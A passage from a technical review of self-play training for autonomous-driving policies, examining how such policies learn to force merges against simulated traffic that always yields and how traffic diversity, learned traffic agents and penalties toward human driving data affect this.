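The choice of scenes explains part of the difference. On 1,000 randomly chosen Waymo scenes, the BehaviorBench policy caused collisions among IDM cars in 1.4% of cases instead of 4.0%. GigaFlow's total collision rate on Waymax was 0.4%. The two simulators use different versions of IDM and count collisions differently, so the remaining gap is approximate.

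Distelzweig and colleagues call GigaFlow's reward conditioning a compelling way to close the gap, but say it needs a huge amount of training and a careful choice of weights. They used their own conditioned policies mainly as traffic. In the one experiment where these policies controlled the ego vehicle, all the other cars followed IDM. The normal version caused collisions in 3.7% of the difficult scenes, nearly the same as the 4.0% for the policy with fixed weights.

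At 10¹¹ steps, reward conditioning had brought no clear improvement among IDM cars. The comparison is confounded because the conditioned policy also had a richer reward and different controls. It also does not show how the conditioned policy would perform among SMART agents or replayed cars.

Sisask and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They also used reward conditioning, and they tested two policies on the same Waymax test as GigaFlow. The policies collided in 2.2% and 4.3% of scenes, five to ten times as often as GigaFlow. Both networks were about a tenth the size of GigaFlow's and had far less training. The amount of training alone does not explain the results, since the worse policy had trained for 630 simulated years and the better one for only 57. The two policies also had different network designs.

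The variety of roads matters as well as the variety of drivers. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) mainly examines adding human recordings to self-play, but also reports results for self-play alone. With 10 training maps, the policy caused collisions among IDM cars in 42.8% of scenes. With 10,000 maps the figure was 3.2%, and with 50,000 it was 3.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Adding maps beyond 10,000 therefore did not measurably reduce collisions, and those that remain may have to do with the other drivers.

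An experiment that varied diversity and scale separately could settle the question. Researchers would train four kinds of policy on the same maps with the same network, one for each combination of fixed or varied reward weights and the presence or absence of blind drivers. They would run each for 10¹² steps, testing it at 10¹¹ steps and again at the end. For a fair comparison, every policy would drive the ego vehicle with the same reward weights during testing, first among its own copies and then among IDM cars, SMART agents and followers with different reaction times.

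If diversity matters most, the policies that trained among varied drivers should do nearly as well among unfamiliar drivers as among copies of themselves by 10¹¹ steps. If scale matters most, even the policy with fixed weights should catch up by 10¹² steps. If GigaFlow's success required both, only the policies trained with varied drivers will keep improving. BehaviorBench's 10¹¹ steps took about 20 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors. At that speed, three runs of each kind would take about 100 days on one such machine.

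### Adding other drivers to self-play

Several projects in 2026 tried to make self-play traffic less uniform. *TerraZero*, from the vehicle-software company Applied Intuition, combines randomised reward weights with rule-based drivers. Some of these drivers follow IDM in default, assertive or cautious modes and may switch modes during an episode. Others use a planner like PDM-Closed. The scenes also contain roadworks, crashed vehicles and pedestrians who cross without warning. *TerraZero* uses this mixture because, according to the paper, a policy trained only against itself can settle into "degenerate, perfectly symmetric equilibria".

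TerraZero scored 94.2 on Val14, just ahead of GigaFlow's 93.8. On interPlan, which adds hazards and dense traffic to nuPlan scenes, it scored 70.9, compared with 63.7 for the best earlier planner and 42.1 for BehaviorBench's self-play policy. It drives much better in these scenes than earlier learned policies.

Both benchmarks, however, use reactive traffic based on IDM, and TerraZero had trained among IDM cars. Its scores therefore don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of driver. The same is true of Tang's early self-play experiment. Adding IDM cars to training could also bring back part of the original problem, because they brake for anyone who gets in front. If the policy can recognise them by their driving, it can learn to push in front of them while driving more carefully around copies of itself.

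Separate TerraZero tests used replayed traffic to measure how well policies drove in unfamiliar cities. The average safety score ranged only from 0.72 to 0.74, whichever maps a policy had trained on. This is good evidence that the driving skills carry over to new roads. It is not evidence that they carry over to new drivers, because every policy trained with the same kinds of driver.

Self-play gave *DriveZero* no consistent advantage across six tests, even though the self-play version trained for twice as many updates. If those tests contain no drivers who resist, they are unlikely to show that a policy has learned to deal with resistance.

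Another approach rewards some of the copies for being difficult. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) reward half of the cars for putting their neighbours in situations where the policy is uncertain because it has too little experience to judge well. The other half learn to drive safely among them. Compared with ordinary self-play, the method raised the result on nuPlan's Val14 scenes from 98.0% to 99.1%, and on another dataset, Argoverse 2, from 78.0% to 82.4%. These percentages are not on the same scale as the nuPlan scores above.

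The uncertainty signal identifies difficult situations. Cars with the highest uncertainty collided, left the road or failed to finish 14.8 times as often as those with the lowest. This could help against private conventions, since a car that breaks one puts its neighbours in an unfamiliar position. But once all copies of the policy confidently expect a merging car to go first, low uncertainty might only mean that they agree with each other.

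None of this research measured how people on public roads respond to a self-play policy. The TerraZero paper leaves tests on real vehicles to future work. Xiaomi states that it adds self-play when training its cars for deployment, but the statement includes no data on whether other drivers brake when one of those cars cuts in.

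## Does human driving data prevent it?

Human driving data makes a policy drive more like a person, but no experiment has shown that it stops a policy from relying on other drivers to brake. Engineers use this data to train traffic agents that respond more like people than IDM cars do, and to penalise the policy for departing from human driving. Both uses depend on imitation, which is least reliable in forced cut-ins because ordinary recordings contain few of them.

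### How a learned traffic agent picks its next move

SMART, the learned traffic agent in several of the tests above, picks each car's next half-second of movement from a fixed list. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SMART*, made the list by cutting recorded paths into half-second pieces and grouping similar ones. A neural network looks at a car's past movements, the nearby road and the movements of other road users within 50 m, then gives every item on the list a probability. Training adjusts the network to reduce

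loss = −log p(recorded movement | past movements, road, nearby road users).

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often recorded drivers made each movement. It does not reward a car for avoiding a crash. A car controlled by SMART brakes for a cut-in only as much as people did in scenes that the network treats as similar.

This is an advantage over IDM when the recordings contain such scenes. But a policy learning by trial and error can enter a 2 m gap thousands of times, which few recorded drivers would ever do. *ECoSim* (2026), a method for controlling learned traffic agents, notes that even ordinary merging and overtaking are rare in its data. If nobody in the recordings entered a particular gap, the model had no example of how a human driver responds to it and has to extrapolate from other situations.

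During training, Wu and colleagues replace some recorded movements with close alternatives so that the model learns to cope with its own accumulating errors. This prepares the model for small departures from the data, but a car forcing its way in just ahead is a much larger departure.

If the guess is wrong, the follower may carry on as if the lane were clear, in which case the policy crashes and learns to wait. The follower may also yield too dependably. People often move into a gap after the driver behind has started to make room, so in recordings a car arriving ahead and a follower slowing down tend to go together. A model that learned this association could slow for anyone who enters, including a car that no one had made room for. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* lists confusing cause and effect in this way as a known weakness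 of imitation. A policy could exploit such a follower just as it exploits an IDM car.

### Testing the response to an intruder

In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested what learned traffic agents do when the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path. They built 2,636 nuPlan scenes in which the ego vehicle turns, changes lane, merges or changes speed differently from the recording. They checked each path by hand and kept only conflicts that the other drivers could reasonably avoid. Cars replayed from the recordings caused 0.98 collisions with the ego vehicle per scene.

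The table compares four learned models. MTR was designed to predict paths, CTG is an early diffusion model, and CAT-K is SMART with extra training on its own simulated driving.

| Model | Average distance from recorded paths | Collisions per scene when the model drives every car | Collisions per scene when the ego vehicle departs from the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.078 | 0.146 |
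| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CAT-K | 0.80 m | 0.010 | 0.143 |

SMART's collisions rose elevenfold when it no longer controlled the ego vehicle. A model that drives every car can coordinate them, but it may not predict what a separately controlled car will do. In one illustrated scene, the ego vehicle joins the main road earlier than in the recording. A following car controlled by CAT-K brakes too little and hits it, while one controlled by CTG barely deviates from its recorded path.

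A simulated driver can score better on this benchmark without driving more like a human. The benchmark counts a collision against the follower when it runs into the ego vehicle, so a follower that braked for every vehicle cutting in would get a perfect collision score. That follower would also be the easiest for a policy to exploit by pushing in. The benchmark doesn't record how often people would have braked in these scenes, so it can't show whether a simulated driver yields more reliably than people do.

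SMART cars may also avoid some collisions by braking unrealistically hard. Their acceleration or braking exceeded 6 m/s² in 9.7% of time steps, compared with 0.16% for the replayed cars. These figures don't separate braking from speeding up, and SMART's limited list of movements may account for part of the 9.7%.

The choice of model and its settings can change how risky it is to push into traffic. In *AutoWorld* (2026), the ego vehicle's collision rate with other road users was 10–13% among the paper's own traffic agents and 35–38% among a rival model's. *Apollo World* (2026) has a single set of traffic agents with adjustable aggressiveness. In scenes with dense interaction, the ego vehicle's collision rate ranged from 2.1% at the most conservative setting to 15.6% at the most aggressive. Data alone does not determine how willing these simulated drivers are to yield, because the designer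 chooses the setting.

### What a realism score measures

Researchers usually judge learned traffic models by a realism score from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. The score compares features of simulated driving, such as speed, acceleration and distance to other objects, with a recording of the same scene. In the standard test, the traffic model also controls the ego vehicle, so the simulated drivers never face a separately controlled car that forces its way into traffic.

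The score can also penalise reasonable driving. *SPACeR* shows a car that drove straight on and stayed on the road but got a low map score because the recorded driver had turned into a car park. Similarity to recordings also does not predict how a model reacts. In the table above, CTG stays closer to the recorded paths than MTR but has four times as many collisions when the ego vehicle departs from the recording.

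### Replaying people exactly

Log replay uses recorded human driving, so nobody has to guess how the other drivers would behave, but a policy can neither force a replayed car to yield nor negotiate with it. Replay can also make the task too easy. If a driver in the log slowed to let in the car that the policy now controls, the replayed car slows at the same moment whatever the policy does, so the policy gets the gap without having to negotiate for it.

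*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, by Daphne Cornelisse and colleagues, includes policies trained entirely among cars that replayed recorded human paths. These policies caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of test scenes with replayed cars but in 0.8–1.2% when copies of themselves drove the other cars, so training among real human paths had not prepared them for traffic that responds.

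### Adding a penalty for crashes

Imitation doesn't directly penalise crashes, so some researchers combine it with reinforcement learning when they train the simulated traffic. *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called RTR. Its cars copy recorded motorway driving and lose a point for a collision or for leaving the road. They also train in scenes designed by safety engineers, where a scripted car may cut in suddenly or brake hard. These scenes have no recordings to copy, so the cars learn from the penalty alone.

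In ordinary scenes, RTR reduced the collision rate from 0.89% for imitation alone to 0.38%. In the designed scenes, the rate fell from 12.1% to 3.6%, and on types of designed scene that were absent from training, it fell from 11.8% to 5.0%. The cars followed the recordings slightly less closely, ending up 5.2 m from the real car's position after five seconds instead of 4.5 m.

This makes the traffic more competent, but it may also make it easier to exploit. Under Tang's reward, pushing in scored higher than waiting when fewer than about 3.7% of followers failed to brake. If RTR's rates applied to forced merges, a policy would learn to wait among the imitation-only cars and to push in among the improved ones, though the advantage of pushing in would be slight. This comparison is only illustrative, because the designed scenes mix several manoeuvres. Still, a penalty for every crash trains followers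 to yield whenever they can, whether or not a person would.

*Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models* (Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues, 2025) examined how a collision penalty affects the realism of simulated traffic at German motorway entrances and exits. The best imitation method trained cars to follow recorded paths and to produce traffic that a second network could not distinguish from real traffic. These cars collided at a rate of 0.39%, compared with 0.8% for IDM cars with MOBIL lane changes. Adding a collision penalty cut the rate to 0.17%, but the cars left the road in 2.3% of time steps instead of 0.6% and strayed further from the recorded paths. The model controlled every car in these tests, so the results do not show how its cars would react if a car driven by a different policy cut in front of them.

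### Penalising departures from human driving

Engineers can also leave the traffic as it is and restrain the policy. They first train a reference policy, τ, to imitate recorded drivers, and freeze it. They then train the driving policy, π, to maximise

average total reward − λ × D(τ, π), where D(τ, π) = Σ τ(a) log[τ(a)/π(a)].

The sum runs over the possible actions a, and training averages D over the situations the policy gets into. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when both policies give every action the same probability and grows as the policy gives less probability to actions the human reference would take. The weight λ sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify departing from the human reference.

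Take the earlier merge in which every simulated driver yields, forcing earns 100 points and waiting earns 60. Divide the points by 100 and treat the merge as a single decision. If the human reference would force its way in 2% of the time, the best policy depends on the weight:

| Weight λ | How often the policy forces the merge |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 30% |
| 1 | 3% |

A small penalty weight leaves most of the exploit in place. A large one nearly removes it, but also keeps the policy close to the reference in situations where the reference drives badly. Published systems apply the penalty at every time step, so their weights are not comparable with these.

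The calculation does not include how real followers behave. If 10% of them failed to brake, forcing a merge would be worth 40 points on the road instead of 100, but the simulated reward and the penalty would stay the same, so the policy would force just as many merges.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky applied the idea to driving in 2024 with a method called human-regularised PPO. Similar penalties had already helped programs coordinate with people in the board game Diplomacy. According to the later paper by Cornelisse and colleagues, the 2024 policies drove more like people and coordinated better with replayed cars. But the simulator was slow. Training for 140 million steps in 200 scenes took five days, which made it hard to test how much human data the method needs.

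### Thirty minutes of human driving

The 2026 study used a much faster simulator. Each policy trained for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Copies of the policy drove all the other cars. The policy earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 point for colliding or leaving the road.

The human data affected training only through the reference policy. Thirty minutes of it consisted of nine-second clips from 200 scenes. The researchers used only the path of Waymo's own car, which an expert drove, because it was the cleanest recording in each scene. The table gives results for 10,000 scenes that the policies had not trained on.

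| Human data | Collisions among copies | Collisions among replayed cars | At-fault collisions among replayed cars | Left the road among replayed cars | Completed safely among replayed cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
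| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

The policy anchored to 30 minutes of human driving data caused two-thirds fewer collisions than the policy trained without human data. However, it left the road more often, so the two policies completed almost the same share of scenes safely. SMART, trained on 2,500 times as much human driving data, caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes when it controlled the ego vehicle.

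Like nuPlan's score, the at-fault figure leaves out collisions in which the car behind hits the ego vehicle after a forced cut-in. Subtracting at-fault collisions from the total shows that the remaining collisions rose from about 0.6% to 1.3% with 30 minutes of human driving data. The margins of error are wide, and the increase may have a harmless cause, since the anchored policy took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene instead of 3.8, which gave replayed cars more time to run into it.

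Its crashes were less severe. Among at-fault collisions, the share that changed the ego vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%, and the largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 m/s.

Cornelisse and colleagues report that, in videos, the anchored policies keep longer following distances, avoid cutting in and yield at junctions more than the policies without human data. They do not count the cut-ins or measure how hard other cars braked, so the size of the difference is unknown.

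Part of the change may come from slowing down a policy trained with an unusually strong incentive to hurry. The discount factor is 0.99 per tenth of a second, so arriving five seconds later reduces the value of reaching the destination to about 60%. With the discount factor in *DriveZero*, the same delay reduces it to 78%. A discount factor closer to 1 might remove some of the pushing without any human data, but the study does not test this.

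The benefit is less clear among cars that react. The researchers picked the 200 scenes in which the recorded path of Waymo's car crossed other paths most often, and ran each policy ten times in each. With 30 minutes of human data, at-fault collisions fell from 4.9% to 2.6% among replayed cars. Among IDM cars, which react, they fell from 3.8% to 2.8% with 30 minutes of data but only to 3.6% with three hours. All three policies completed about 89% of the scenes safely among IDM cars. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how far these results apply to real roads.

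### A stronger reference and a new city

*SPACeR* replaces the small reference policy with CAT-K, which learned from a large set of recordings and takes the whole scene as input. It also reverses the penalty from D(τ, π) to D(π, τ), which matters for rare manoeuvres. Suppose a policy forces its way in 90% of the time. If the human reference does so in 2% of cases, D(τ, π) is about 2.2 and D(π, τ) is about 3.2. If the reference does so in only 0.01% of cases, D(τ, π) is about 2.3, but D(π, τ) rises to 8.0. The original penalty mainly punishes a policy for hardly ever waiting, while the reversed one also punishes it for doing what people almost never do.

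In the paper's tests, the realism score was 0.710 for self-play alone, 0.716 for human-regularised PPO and 0.741 for SPACeR. Collision rates differed little, at 3.8%, 4.4% and 3.6% respectively. A weak reference worked almost as well as a strong one. When the reference scored only 0.636 for realism, the resulting policy still reached 0.732. The reference evidently makes the policy drive more like a human without limiting it to the reference's ability.

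SPACeR also proposes its policies as traffic for testing planners. In one illustrated scene, a CAT-K car collides with the ego vehicle, while a SPACeR car slows down and avoids the collision. SPACeR treats such responses as a sign of more realistic traffic. But the comparison includes no human response to the same manoeuvre, and a policy training among these cars could learn to rely on them to brake.

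*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* uses the penalty to adapt a driving policy to a new city, in a method called NOMAD. NOMAD takes a policy trained to imitate drivers in Boston and trains it further by self-play on maps of Singapore, where people drive on the left. The simulator uses Singapore's speed limits and typical traffic density, but no recordings of its drivers. The penalty keeps the policy close to the Boston one unless the new roads make a change worthwhile.

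The car reached its destination in over 90% of scenes, up from 42%. Realism, measured against real driving in Singapore, rose from 0.679 to about 0.765. A policy can therefore keep a broadly human style while it learns an unfamiliar road layout. But its training partners were copies of itself, which had learned from Boston drivers and the Singapore map, so it could not learn any difference in how Singapore drivers respond to a car pushing in.

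### Copying the action without the response

A human reference carries some indirect information about other drivers, because people's choices reflect what they have learned from experience about which gaps others will accept. A policy that stays close to those choices will probably attempt fewer cut-ins that only a simulated driver would tolerate.

That information is weakest in rare situations, where the policy needs it most. Thirty minutes of driving, split into 200 clips of nine seconds each, may contain no forced merge, so the reference policy has to extrapolate how a person would handle one, just as a learned traffic agent does. Even among replayed cars, the reference policy trained on 30 minutes of data completed only 37% of ordinary scenes safely.

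The penalty discourages forced merges less where they are more common in the recordings. In the single-merge example with a weight of 0.3, if people in heavy traffic force their way in 20% of the time instead of 2%, the best policy forces 53% of merges instead of 30%, because forcing a merge still works every time against the simulated drivers.

People may also have pushed in for a reason that the policy cannot detect, such as the driver behind waving or flashing their headlights. The policies in the 2026 study observe other road users' positions, sizes, headings and speeds, but not gestures or lights, so a merge with permission can look the same to these policies as one without it.

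Cornelisse and colleagues suggest several additions, including blind drivers like GigaFlow's and occasional traffic controlled by the human reference policy. The human reference would be a useful partner only if it had learned how people react when someone cuts in front of them, but it learned from the path of a single car in each scene. More data from ordinary driving may not fill that gap, since increasing the data from three hours to 30 did not reduce at-fault collisions among replayed cars. Recordings of how the driver behind responds to close cut-ins, including by braking late or refusing to make room, would address the gap directly.
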